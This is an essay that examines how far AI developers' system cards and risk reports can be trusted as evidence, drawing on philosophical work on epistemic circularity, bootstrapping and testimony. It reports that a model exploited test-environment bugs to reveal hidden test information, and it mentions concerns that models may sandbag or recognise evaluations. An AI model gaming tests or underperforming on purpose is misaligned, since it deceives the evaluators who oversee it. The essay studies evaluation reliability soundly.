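# Developers' reports about their own AI systems as evidence, and the problem of circular confirmation

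## Reports, tests and what each asks the reader to trust

Most of what the public knows about AI systems comes from the companies that build them. When Anthropic or OpenAI releases a new model (the trained network behind a product such as Claude or ChatGPT), it usually also publishes a system card, which gives the company's own test results and its own judgement of how safe the model is. A system card is a self-report, meaning a statement about a system's properties by its developer or, in some cases, by the system itself. Customers, regulators and outside researchers have to decide how far to believe it.

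Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model that the company announced on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, how it responds to harmful requests, and how well it writes code. Anthropic ran most of these evaluations in-house. Testing by the developer is called first-party evaluation.

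Third-party evaluation is testing by a body outside the developer. METR, a research non-profit that measures how well models do long technical tasks, tests models from several companies, some of them before release, and publishes summaries. Some governments have their own testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Outside testers get very different levels of access. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, distinguishes "black box" audits, done without the developer's help, from "white box" audits, where the developer opens up its models and processes. The agency wanted both first-party and third-party evaluation. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the same report, explains that a developer has better access to the relevant material but may go easier on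 itself than an outsider would.

### Evidence and trust

A piece of evidence supports a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For a claim *H* and a piece of evidence *E*,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

A reader who knows the ratio multiplies it by the odds they gave the claim beforehand, and the product is the odds they should give it now. A ratio of 1 changes nothing. For example:

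If developers report a passed safety test for 90 in 100 safe models and 30 in 100 unsafe ones, a reported pass is three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.9 / 0.3 = 3). A reader who started at even odds that a model is safe should move to 3 to 1, or 75%, after seeing a reported pass.

Most disputes about self-reports concern the denominator of that fraction, which is how often a developer with an unsafe model would still report that it is safe, either because its tests missed the fault or because it chose not to disclose it. Hardly anyone doubts that a developer with a safe model would report it as safe.

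Evidence is trust-dependent when it would look the same if the claim were false and its source mistaken or dishonest. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contains a small example. In its table of safety scores by category of forbidden content, one score for hate, 0.868, has a footnote. OpenAI writes there that it investigated the score and found that it came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which don't break its policies. That may well be right, but a reader who has only the card would see the same footnote and table if the investigation had been careless and its conclusion wrong.

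Tests require trust too, because almost everyone learns about a test by reading a report of it. If an outside laboratory wrote the report, readers are trusting the laboratory. This can take a lot of trust, as METR's (2026) summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR tried to measure the length of software task the model could handle, and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment, in one case by packing code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness (the software around a model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions). Readers of the result therefore rely on METR's decisions about which runs were cheating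 and what to do about them.

They also rely a little on OpenAI. The company supplied the model and written answers to METR's questions, and METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff the right to review and approve the post. Money is less of a concern here because, according to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for such work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models.

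Readers have to trust whoever reported a test result unless they rerun the test themselves. Those who rerun it still depend on the people who wrote the test, and on the developer's servers to deliver the model named on the label. Reports and tests therefore differ in how much trust they require. Since nearly all evidence requires some trust, it is more useful to ask whose error or dishonesty would leave the evidence looking the same. A score in a system card would look the same if the developer had made an error or been dishonest. METR's summary would look the same if METR had done so, or if OpenAI had made certain kinds of errors or concealed certain things.

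*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), an article on the technology site VentureBeat, repeats Anthropic's statement that its new model did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure of an automated audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios. Someone who reads this claim at both Anthropic and VentureBeat still has only one source for it, because the article would repeat any mistake Anthropic made in the audit.

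### One system card, claim by claim

The model in that article is Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it, dated 22 September, is a good document to practise on because its opening summary mixes claims of very different standing. These claims fall into four kinds, according to what an outsider would need in order to check them.

Scores on tests that anyone with access to the model can rerun are the easiest to check. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 did well on benchmarks including Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions. The model is on public sale at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a run that produced ten million tokens of answers would cost $200 plus the cost of the input. If a benchmark's questions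 are public, a sceptic can repeat the measurement for perhaps a few hundred dollars.

Outsiders repeating Anthropic's tests would also need its settings, because scores depend on the tools and the amount of reasoning the tester allows. Anthropic helps by printing the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam in an appendix to the Fable 5.1 card. It says in the same card that it generally takes figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself. A comparison table can therefore contain several companies' self-reports, and even a reader who trusts Anthropic completely still has to ask whether the other companies' figures are reliable.

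Rerunning a result also requires the test, which may be private even when the model is public. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes an executive at Deloitte Consulting who found that the model caught 72% of known bugs in the firm's code reviews, against 56% for its predecessor, Opus 5. Anyone can rent the model, but repeating the comparison would require Deloitte's code. The scenarios in the automated audit seem to be private too. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic calls the audit its most comprehensive alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and reports the best scores of any model so far. An outsider could learn something by writing 2,000 new scenarios, but couldn't learn from them whether Anthropic had scored its own correctly.

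Other results require special access to the model. Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, one with reduced safety training, could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1, but the public can't buy it. Anthropic also tested the released model as a coding agent without the extra production safeguards, and it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Ordinary customers can't repeat that test either, because they get the model with the safeguards on.

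Outside researchers mostly can't check cybersecurity scores by rerunning the tests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matches or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. A researcher who ran a hacking benchmark through a normal account would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8, and might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had inflated its numbers. To test Opus 5.5 itself, they would need a place in Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals, or a testing agreement like the one OpenAI made with METR, which gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and what METR calls a "railfree" version.

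Outside testers sometimes get such access to Claude models. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic had external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and took their input into account in its risk decisions. In the Opus 5.5 summary, however, Anthropic describes the cyber suite as internal. It also concludes that the model could help with known biological and chemical weapons but falls short of the threshold for helping create new ones. In that discussion, Anthropic refers to its own portfolio of evaluations and doesn't mention an outside tester.

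Other statements rest on internal records. The most important is about the pace of Anthropic's own research. The company watches this because if AI systems began to speed up the work of building their successors, the rest of the world would have less time to prepare for each new model. Anthropic states that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Outsiders can check almost none of this on their own, because the evidence is in the company's records, and buying access to the model doesn't include access to those.

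Anthropic nevertheless brings in outside testing here, which it says "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) describes the test in its summary of its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR worked unpaid, had access to the model for ten business days, and set it five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR also notes that it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

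"Consistent with" is a weak phrase. It means that METR's findings were to be expected if Anthropic's statement is true, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how surprising they would have been if the statement were false. The findings probably do count for something, since a model that struggles with long research tasks is unlikely to have doubled a laboratory's speed. But that speed also depends on how many staff use the model and for which parts of their work, and five tasks can't settle that. Later tests of released models provide the same kind of evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study from November, evaluated public models for abilities that bear on research acceleration. According to the rest of its title, these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

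Outside reviewers can check a report more closely when the company shares its records. METR (2026) used non-public material to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Among larger problems, it found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that readers with only the summary were unlikely to spot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

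The claims that people quote most are overall judgements, and these are the hardest to check. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), published with redactions, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as "low". Misalignment here means that the model pursues something its makers did not intend. The rating is the conclusion of a long argument with eight main claims, not a measurement. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. An outsider can follow the reasoning and look for gaps, and Anthropic lists some possible ones itself, such as that models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes. But the outsider can't recompute the rating, and two careful people with all the same data might well choose different words for the risk.

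In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the earlier Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. By 1 September the rating was "low", a change Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating therefore does respond to events, which is a point in its favour, but Anthropic decides how large an event has to be to change it. METR's test does not help check this rating, because METR did not try to assess whether Opus 5.5 has any particular alignment properties.

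A reader who can neither rerun the tests nor open the records may ask instead whether the company's methods are any good. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card includes a section on the reliability of its own alignment assessment, which examines, among other things, whether the model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. But this section comes from the same source the reader is trying to evaluate. Philosophers have long asked whether a source can confirm its own reliability in this way, a worry they call epistemic circularity. If it can't, the question that matters more in practice is how much its other claims should count.

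## How a source comes to confirm its own reliability

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that if people doubt a man's honesty, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. He would say he was honest either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that Reid used this comparison against attempts like Descartes's, which tried to show that his clearest perceptions were true by relying on premises drawn from those same perceptions. Reid thought that anyone who seriously doubts reasoning should also doubt a proof that reasoning works.

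The man's answer is plainly trust-dependent evidence, but some attempts to support a source with its own word are harder to spot. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) studied one that concerns sense perception. To show that perception is reliable, you could compile a track record. Someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there is. Someone else believes there is a tree in front of him, and there is. If 97% of a large, well-chosen sample of such beliefs turn out to be true, it seems to follow that perception is reliable.

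But people found out that the goldfinch was there by looking. Alston considers the alternatives and finds that they all depend on looking too. A camera could record the scene, but somebody would have to look at the photograph or at the instrument that reads it. He even imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could work out where the goldfinch must have been, as astronomers worked out the existence of Neptune before anyone had seen it, but scientists would have had to build that science from observations. The popular argument that perception must be reliable because it lets people make successful predictions has the same problem, since people find out whether a prediction came true by looking.

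Alston calls this epistemic circularity because it comes from the situation of the people using the argument. In a logically circular argument, by contrast, the conclusion is one of the premises, as in "perception is reliable, therefore perception is reliable". Alston's premises are all about birds, trees and what people believed about them, and the reliability of perception isn't among them. But to explain why we are entitled to those premises, we have to say that perception is reliable. Creatures with some other way of detecting goldfinches could use the same premises without circularity.

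Alston thinks such arguments can justify their conclusions even though they are circular. In his view, a person can be justified in believing that there is a tree in front of them (roughly, can have good enough grounds for the belief) just because it looks that way and they have no reason to think otherwise. They don't first need to establish that perception is reliable. If so, the premises of the track-record argument are justified and the induction is sound, so the conclusion is justified too.

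Alston acknowledges that an argument like this can't persuade someone who really doubts perception, because that person won't accept the premises. He later added a more damaging point, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the same can be said for gazing into a crystal ball. If crystal balls are reliable, a track record compiled by consulting one will show that they are. People usually ask about reliability to tell good sources from bad ones, and this kind of argument doesn't help with that.

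### A fuel gauge and a stranger

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel made the problem vivid in 2000 with the story of Roxanne, who has a fuel gauge in her car. The gauge is in fact reliable, but Roxanne has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out what she does:

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She believes, because of the reading, that the tank is full.
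3. She combines the two beliefs and concludes that on this occasion the reading matched the contents of the tank.
4. She does the same on many other days, whatever the gauge reads, and each time she records another match.
5. She notes that the gauge has matched the tank every time, and concludes that it is reliable.

Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. If the needle had been stuck at "full" the whole time, she would have compiled the same perfect record. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. (Statisticians use the word for an unrelated method of resampling data.)

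Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it came from a reliable process. Roxanne's eyes and gauge are reliable, so on the simplest version of the theory she is justified in believing both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. The rest of her reasoning is elementary deduction and ordinary induction. The whole procedure therefore seems legitimate under reliabilism, and Vogel took that as a reason to reject the theory.

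Titelbaum shows that the induction in step 5 isn't to blame by changing the story slightly. Suppose Roxanne knows from the start that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. From a single reading of "full", she believes that the tank is full, concludes that the gauge was right this once, and deduces that it is always right. Her conclusion is just as bad as before, although she has done no induction.

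Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, compares Roxanne's procedure with a more direct one. Raymond visits an island with three kinds of inhabitant. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond meets a stranger, has no idea which kind the man is, and asks him whether he is a knight. The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him. Barnett calls this self-verification.

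Both procedures are epistemically circular, but Raymond's could have counted against its source, because the stranger could have said no. A fool says no to that question half the time, so if only knights and fools lived on the island, a yes would be some evidence that the stranger was a knight. Roxanne's procedure can't count against the gauge, because she treats every possible reading as a success. Barnett concludes that self-verification can sometimes justify a little more confidence in a source, and that bootstrapping never can.

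Even so, the stranger's yes doesn't help Raymond tell whether he is a knight or a knave. A knave would also say yes, since for him that is the wrong answer. The yes is evidence only that the stranger isn't a fool. An AI developer that describes its own safety tests as sound gives the same sort of evidence, and readers usually worry more that the developer is like the knave than like the fool.

### Whether reliability has to come first

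An obvious diagnosis is that Roxanne believes the gauge too early. Stewart Cohen, who made this problem central to the theory of knowledge in 2002, formulated the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Roxanne doesn't know that her gauge is reliable, so by this principle she never knows that the tank is full, and her procedure fails on the first day.

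Cohen argued that any theory without such a principle makes knowledge too easy to get. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) retells one of Cohen's examples, in which a father and son are shopping for a red table. The son worries that a table they see might be white with red lights shining on it. The father replies that it looks red, so it is red, so it can't be a white table under red lights. Each step seems to follow, even though the father hasn't checked the lights.

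Barnett has a good argument that the problem must start this early. Suppose that Roxanne *is* justified on the first day in believing that the tank is full. She can see that the gauge reads "full", so she must also be justified in believing that the gauge is right, because it would be very strange to be sure of the reading and the fuel level but undecided about whether they match. The same goes for the other nine days. But if she is justified in believing that the gauge has been right ten times out of ten, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it is reliable. A gauge that showed one of five possible readings at random would be right all ten times only about once in ten million tries. Because each later step is so hard to reject, Barnett concludes that she shouldn't have believed the first reading.

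One objection is that small risks of error accumulate. You can be justified in believing each sentence of a long book and still doubt that the book contains no mistakes, so perhaps Roxanne is justified about each day but not about all ten together. Barnett replies that ten days are too few for the risk to add up to much. The chance that a reliable gauge gives a wrong reading in ten days is small, and the chance that a bad gauge gives ten correct readings is negligible.

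Barnett's argument applies well beyond fuel gauges. He holds that it is wrong to believe a doubtful source about anything, and that believing it about its own reliability is no worse than believing it about any other topic. A reader who distrusts a company's statement that its testing methods are sound should therefore also distrust the test results that the company reports on the same authority.

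However, the demand to establish reliability first creates another problem. If Roxanne needs to know that her gauge is reliable before she can learn anything from it, she has to check it with another source, such as her eyes. But then she first needs to know that her eyes are reliable, which takes a further source. She has a finite number of sources, so she will eventually have to go back to one she has already used. The ancient sceptics knew a version of this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. You need a reliable test of truth to tell true beliefs from false ones, but to know that the test is reliable, you need to know already that some of the beliefs it approves are true, so if both demands hold, nobody knows anything.

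In *Frictional Coherentism* (2011), a comment on a book by Ernest Sosa, Wright describes the resulting dilemma. If you have to know that a source is reliable before you can learn from it, it's hard to see how you could ever find out that it is, but dropping that requirement seems to permit Roxanne's reasoning. Cohen took both problems seriously, and as Markie notes in *Easy knowledge* (2005), his own solutions still allow some knowledge from sources that a person has not yet shown to be reliable.

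Wright's solution, as Titelbaum describes it, is that people are entitled to trust a few fundamental processes, such as perception, without evidence that they work. Fuel gauges are not among them, so Roxanne still has to check hers. This gives the right answers but looks a little convenient. A critic will ask why perception qualifies and crystal balls don't. We can't do without perception, but that is a reason to trust it whether or not it is accurate.

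Cohen's principle is also too weak in one respect. Barnett adapts an example from Jonathan Weisberg in which a man called Charles knows that his barometer is reliable, but not whether it is perfect or makes occasional mistakes. Each day for a hundred days he reads it, becomes completely certain that the reading is right, and adds another success to the record. At the end he concludes that the barometer is perfect. Charles reasons as Roxanne does, but the principle doesn't rule this out, because he knew all along that his source was reliable. Barnett proposes limiting Charles's confidence in each reading to the barometer's expected reliability, which is the average of its possible rates of correct answers, weighted by how probable each rate is.

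### Investigations that can't go wrong

Titelbaum looks for the fault in the investigation as a whole. On his account, Roxanne's procedure is bad because she knows before she starts that it can only come out in the gauge's favour. He calls this a no-lose investigation and gives an exact definition. Take a person who is about to investigate some claim, and who knows when the investigation will end. It is a no-lose investigation if all of these hold:

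1. Before it starts, the claim is not justified for that person.
2. Before it starts, the person knows that the investigation will not leave them with justification for believing that the claim is false.
3. Before it starts, the person knows that if the claim is true, it will be justified for them by the end.

An investigation that met only the first two conditions might just be a waste of time, like looking for oil with a broken drill. The third condition makes it objectionable by adding a possible gain to an inquiry that carries no risk.

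Titelbaum tells a story in which some Italian nobles arrive at the court of a King of England with a jester called Giacomo, who is rumoured to be a great seducer. The King knows that the rumour comes from an unreliable source, so he orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true tales if he is a ladies' man and invent convincing ones if he isn't. The King can be sure that he will obey, because the penalty for disobedience is death and the nobles know the truth and would expose him. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, and he spends the evening telling true stories of his conquests.

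Titelbaum thinks it is absurd to say that the King has learned anything about the rumour, and it's hard to disagree, since the King would have heard an evening of convincing stories whether or not the jester was telling the truth. A simple reliabilist, however, may have to say that he has learned something, because the jester was in fact telling the truth and the King formed his beliefs by listening to him. In a note, Titelbaum sharpens the point with a version in which the King leaves on urgent business and later asks an earl whether the jester told plenty of tales. The King could have predicted the earl's reply word for word before the evening began. If the reply could still give him new justification, he would have a reason to collect information he already had.

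Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis but had a doubt about it, because the process by which you know that you are conscious can never show that you aren't, yet nothing seems wrong with it. Titelbaum answers that this case does not meet his first condition. You can never investigate whether you are conscious while lacking justification for believing that you are, whereas Roxanne starts with no evidence about her gauge.

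Titelbaum admits some exceptions, mostly involving people who lose information during the inquiry. For example, Luke Skywalker confronts Darth Vader to find out whether there is still good in him. If there is, Luke will find out, but if there isn't, Vader will kill him and Luke will never have justification for believing anything again. Luke's inquiry is sensible even though it meets the three conditions, so Titelbaum restricts his ban to people who will keep the relevant knowledge they started with.

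I find the ban more convincing than most of its rivals, partly because it is such an old idea.

Karl Popper held that a theory can be tested only if it could be shown to be false, and Titelbaum traces the idea back to Francis Bacon. Titelbaum argues that a theory of justification can avoid no-lose investigations only in a few ways, such as letting people trust some processes without prior evidence of their reliability, as Wright does, or requiring that people can always tell when they lack justification. The last requirement works because it allows the investigation to go against the gauge. If Roxanne could tell at the end that she still had no justification for trusting her gauge, then by her third condition she would have evidence that it was unreliable.

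An investigation can be a real test for the developer that runs it but not for the people who read about it. When Anthropic examined whether its model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, it could have found that the model did, so the inquiry was a real one for Anthropic. But suppose a reader knew that a company would publish such a finding only if it was reassuring, and would otherwise publish something equally reassuring on another subject. That reader would see reassuring news whatever the investigation found.

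### Feedback, and circles that can fail

Weisberg, whose barometer example Barnett borrowed, proposed a different rule, No Feedback, in *Bootstrapping in General* (2010). It applies when someone draws intermediate conclusions from their premises and then uses these to argue for a final conclusion. The argument fails if the premises alone would not make the final conclusion probable enough.

In Roxanne's case the premises are the readings: "full" on Monday, a quarter on Tuesday, and so on. Her intermediate conclusions are about how much fuel was in the tank. The list of readings by itself gives her no reason to think that the gauge is reliable, and everything she believes about the tank came from that list. So her argument fails under No Feedback. Charles's argument fails too, even though he knew his barometer was reliable, because a hundred readings don't by themselves give him reason to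 think that it is perfect.

In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) call Weisberg's blanket rejection of this type of reasoning unwarranted and unwelcome, and argue that some fairly modest restrictions would be enough to block Roxanne's reasoning. They take these restrictions from an older discussion in the philosophy of science, where Clark Glymour had defended something he also called bootstrapping.

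In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Glymour was trying to explain how scientists test theories whose quantities they can't all measure directly. His answer was that they use one part of a theory to calculate a quantity from the data, and then use that quantity to test another part, or even the same part. A law about gases gives a simple example. For a fixed amount of gas, the law relates pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T*:

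$$PV = kT$$

The law doesn't give the value of the constant *k* for a particular sample, so a tester has to find it. Suppose the gas has a pressure of 100 kilopascals in a volume of 3 litres at 300 kelvin. If the law is true, *k* must be 100 × 3 / 300 = 1. The tester then squeezes the gas into 2 litres at the same temperature. With *k* = 1, the law predicts a pressure of 150 kilopascals. The law passes the test if the measured pressure is 150 and fails if it is, say, 180.

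The test is circular, because the tester assumed the law to calculate *k* and then used *k* to test the law. But the circularity is harmless, since assuming the law did not guarantee that the second pressure would be 150. Glymour required that data confirm a hypothesis in this way only if other possible data, put through the same calculation, would have counted against it.

A careless tester could break the requirement by measuring only once. They would calculate *k* = 1 from that measurement, put it back into the law with the same volume and temperature, and find that the law "predicts" the measured pressure of 100 kilopascals. Any measurement would have produced a perfect match. Roxanne makes the same mistake when she uses the gauge to work out how much fuel is in the tank and then compares the answer with the gauge.

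Roxanne could test the gauge better without any new equipment. Suppose she knows that a certain trip uses about half a tank. She could check the gauge before and after making the trip without refuelling. If it reads "full" both times, something is wrong with it. This method still relies on the gauge's own readings, but the gauge could fail the test. Titelbaum seems to have anticipated this, because in his version of the story Roxanne's brother may drive the car or partly refill it each day, so that she can't look for patterns in the readings.

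A gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high would still pass this test. It would drop from "full" to a half as the fuel went from three quarters to one quarter, and Roxanne would then run out of fuel with the dial showing a quarter of a tank. A check can be evidence only if it could fail, but how good the evidence is depends on how many of the faults she is worried about would have shown up.

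### Whether the only fault is failing to persuade

Some philosophers think that circular arguments can give good justification, and that they seem bad only because they can't convince anyone who doubts the conclusion. This view fits Alston's account of perception. It also explains Reid's remark, since people who doubt the man's honesty will doubt his answer. In *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* (2024), Melchior attributes the failure to persuade to principles of rationality, one of which is that an argument gives you reason to believe its conclusion only if you believe enough of its premises.

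Alston points out that such an argument can still be useful to someone who isn't a real doubter. Most people who wonder whether perception is reliable still rely on it. They can accept the premises about goldfinches and use the argument to move from trusting perception in practice to believing explicitly that it deserves trust.

This view doesn't explain Roxanne's case, because she isn't trying to convince anyone. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Roxanne has no information about its reliability, and at the end of her procedure she still has none. On a related proposal, circular arguments fail only when you already have a reason to think the source is unreliable, but Roxanne has no such reason either. Bootstrapping must therefore have some flaw besides its failure to persuade. This matters for readers of system cards, because most of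 them are more like Roxanne than like Reid's doubters, with no particular reason to suspect the company and no independent reason to believe it.

The search for a full diagnosis continues. Michael Cohen (2025), in *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, claims only that a misapplied assumption that the reasoner has perfect recall explains some aspects of the problem. Several things may be wrong with bootstrapping at once, a possibility Titelbaum himself mentions. The disagreement matters less in practice, because almost everyone in it agrees that Roxanne needs to check the tank some other way.

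### The defence of circularity, and why it doesn't help a company much

James Van Cleve is one of the few who would accept Roxanne's reasoning. In a 2003 paper whose title asks whether knowledge is "easy — or impossible", he argues that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping will also rule out knowledge in general. Matthias Steup's *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* (2013) makes a similar case about memory. Nobody can argue that their memory is reliable without using it, because they need it to keep track of the argument. If circularity always made an argument bad, nobody could give a good argument for trusting their memory or any of their other faculties.

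This is a serious defence, and the diagnoses above don't really refute it. Titelbaum says he could accept bootstrapping if that were necessary to avoid scepticism, although he would find it much harder to accept no-lose investigations. Most people will accept some circular support if the only alternative is no knowledge at all.

Perception also does better than a fuel gauge read in Roxanne's way, because it can fail its own checks. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, so sight or touch must be wrong, and people have learned much about the limits of eyesight from such conflicts. Our senses could have contradicted each other constantly, but they mostly agree. Glymour would allow this kind of circular confirmation, although it doesn't prove that perception is reliable, since a consistent illusion would also pass the checks.

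Still, the defence works only for sources that people cannot check independently. Alston calls such a source basic, meaning that any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from it. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are probably all basic. A fuel gauge isn't, because Roxanne can put a dipstick in the tank, or fill the tank to the brim and see whether the gauge reads "full".

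Nothing about the dipstick depends on whether the gauge works, so the two could disagree, and if they did she would find out. She has to trust her eyes to read the dipstick, and she can't check them without circularity, but she also has to trust them to read the gauge. When she checks the gauge against itself, she has to trust the gauge as well, and having to trust her eyes doesn't justify trusting the gauge.

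Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing a person's own faculties from outside sources such as gauges and other people. He suggests that you may be justified in using your own faculties before showing that they are reliable, but that you need some prior reason to trust an outside source. This would rule out Roxanne's and Raymond's reasoning without leading to scepticism. He only sketches the idea, and not everyone will accept it (Reid thought the two cases were alike), but the distinction is sensible.

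A company is an outside source in this sense. Its statements about its models are not basic for anyone, because there are nearly always other ways to check them. Customers can rerun a public benchmark, and METR caught the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey. Testers rely on their own eyes, memories and reasoning, as everyone has to anyway, and at least some of their findings don't depend on the company being right.

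The difficult cases are those that most readers can't check independently, such as Anthropic's statement about the pace of its own research. Van Cleve's defence doesn't carry over from perception to these cases, even though readers lack an independent check in both. Readers can't check Anthropic's statement because the records are closed, and Anthropic could open them to more people, but no one could provide an independent check on perception. Readers can also leave the question of Anthropic's pace open until somebody checks, whereas a person who suspended judgement about everything they saw would not survive long.

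## How far to believe a source of unknown reliability

People often have to act on a developer's claims before anyone has checked them. A hospital considering a model to summarise patient notes must eventually decide whether the model is safe enough to buy. To decide, it needs to know how much confidence to place in a system card whose reliability it can't establish.

Philosophers use "testimony" for what we learn from the word of others, and nearly all accept that we depend on it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that "there is no species of reasoning more common, more useful". Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe a speaker. Reductionists, including Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they also require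 that these reasons not ultimately rest on testimony, and that the hearer have no unanswered reason to think the statement false.

Reid thought it ridiculous to ask a man whether he is honest, but he still treated trust as the default. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when a speaker can't be trusted. In his view, hearers therefore have a right to believe what people tell them unless something counts against it, much as they have a right to believe their eyes.

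Each side has trouble with ordinary cases. If I need evidence that people in general tell the truth, I may have to check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, and eventually I will either go round in a circle or run out of people. No one could check a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology, either. It is also odd to ask how reliable testimony is in general, since most people are very reliable about what music they like and less so about politics.

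Many reductionists therefore ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this subject. But that seems to rule out a three-year-old learning anything from her parents, or a traveller learning the way to his hotel from a stranger in the street. Reid's side can easily account for those cases, but has to explain why you shouldn't believe an anonymous blogger about whom you know nothing good or bad. In Jennifer Lackey's example, you see aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to record that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt it, but no reason to believe it either, since you don't know whether aliens keep diaries, write fiction or use these words as we do.

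Some philosophers mix the two views, for example by requiring reasons from adults but not from small children. For system cards, the two views differ less than they seem to. A reader who follows Hume needs grounds from outside the company for trusting it on each subject, because a company may be very reliable about its prices and less so about how dangerous its product is. A reader who follows Reid can start by believing the company but has to stop if there is a good reason for doubt, and many people would count the company's interest in selling the model as one.

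### Expected reliability

The dispute is mostly about whether a hearer may believe a speaker. The hospital must instead decide how strongly to believe a statement, and Barnett offers a rule for this.

He is on Hume's side in holding that you need prior reason to think a source reliable before you believe it outright. But he points out that ignoring a source of unknown reliability is a mistake too. That would be the right response only if you knew that the source was as likely to be wrong as right, and you don't know that. Your confidence in what it tells you should equal its expected reliability (ER), the weighted average that he also used to limit Charles's confidence in his barometer:

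$$\text{ER} = \sum_{n} P(\text{source is right } n\% \text{ of the time}) \times n\%$$

For example, suppose you think a source is equally likely to be perfect or guessing. If it is perfect, its answer is certainly right, and if it is guessing, its answer is right half the time.

$$\text{ER} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 50\% = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

If this source tells you that a coin landed heads, you should be 75% confident that it did. The rule also covers sources that might be worse than guessing. In Barnett's example, a visitor called Alice meets someone who is equally likely to be a person who always tells the truth or one who always says the opposite. His expected reliability is 1/2, so when he tells her that it will rain, she should be no more confident of rain than before.

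Barnett argues that having more confidence in a source's answers than its expected reliability leads back to bootstrapping. If you ask the first source a thousand questions, only two outcomes are at all likely. Either it is perfect and gets everything right, or it is guessing and gets about half right. If you are more than 75% confident in each answer, you must think the first outcome is more likely, and therefore that the source is probably perfect. But you started at even odds and have checked nothing since, so you have no justification for that conclusion.

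The rule applies only when the source's statement is neutral, which means that you have no reason to think the source more likely to be right when it says yes than when it says no. In symbols, where *S(p)* means that the source says *p*,

$$P(p \mid S(p)) = P(\text{not-}p \mid S(\text{not-}p))$$

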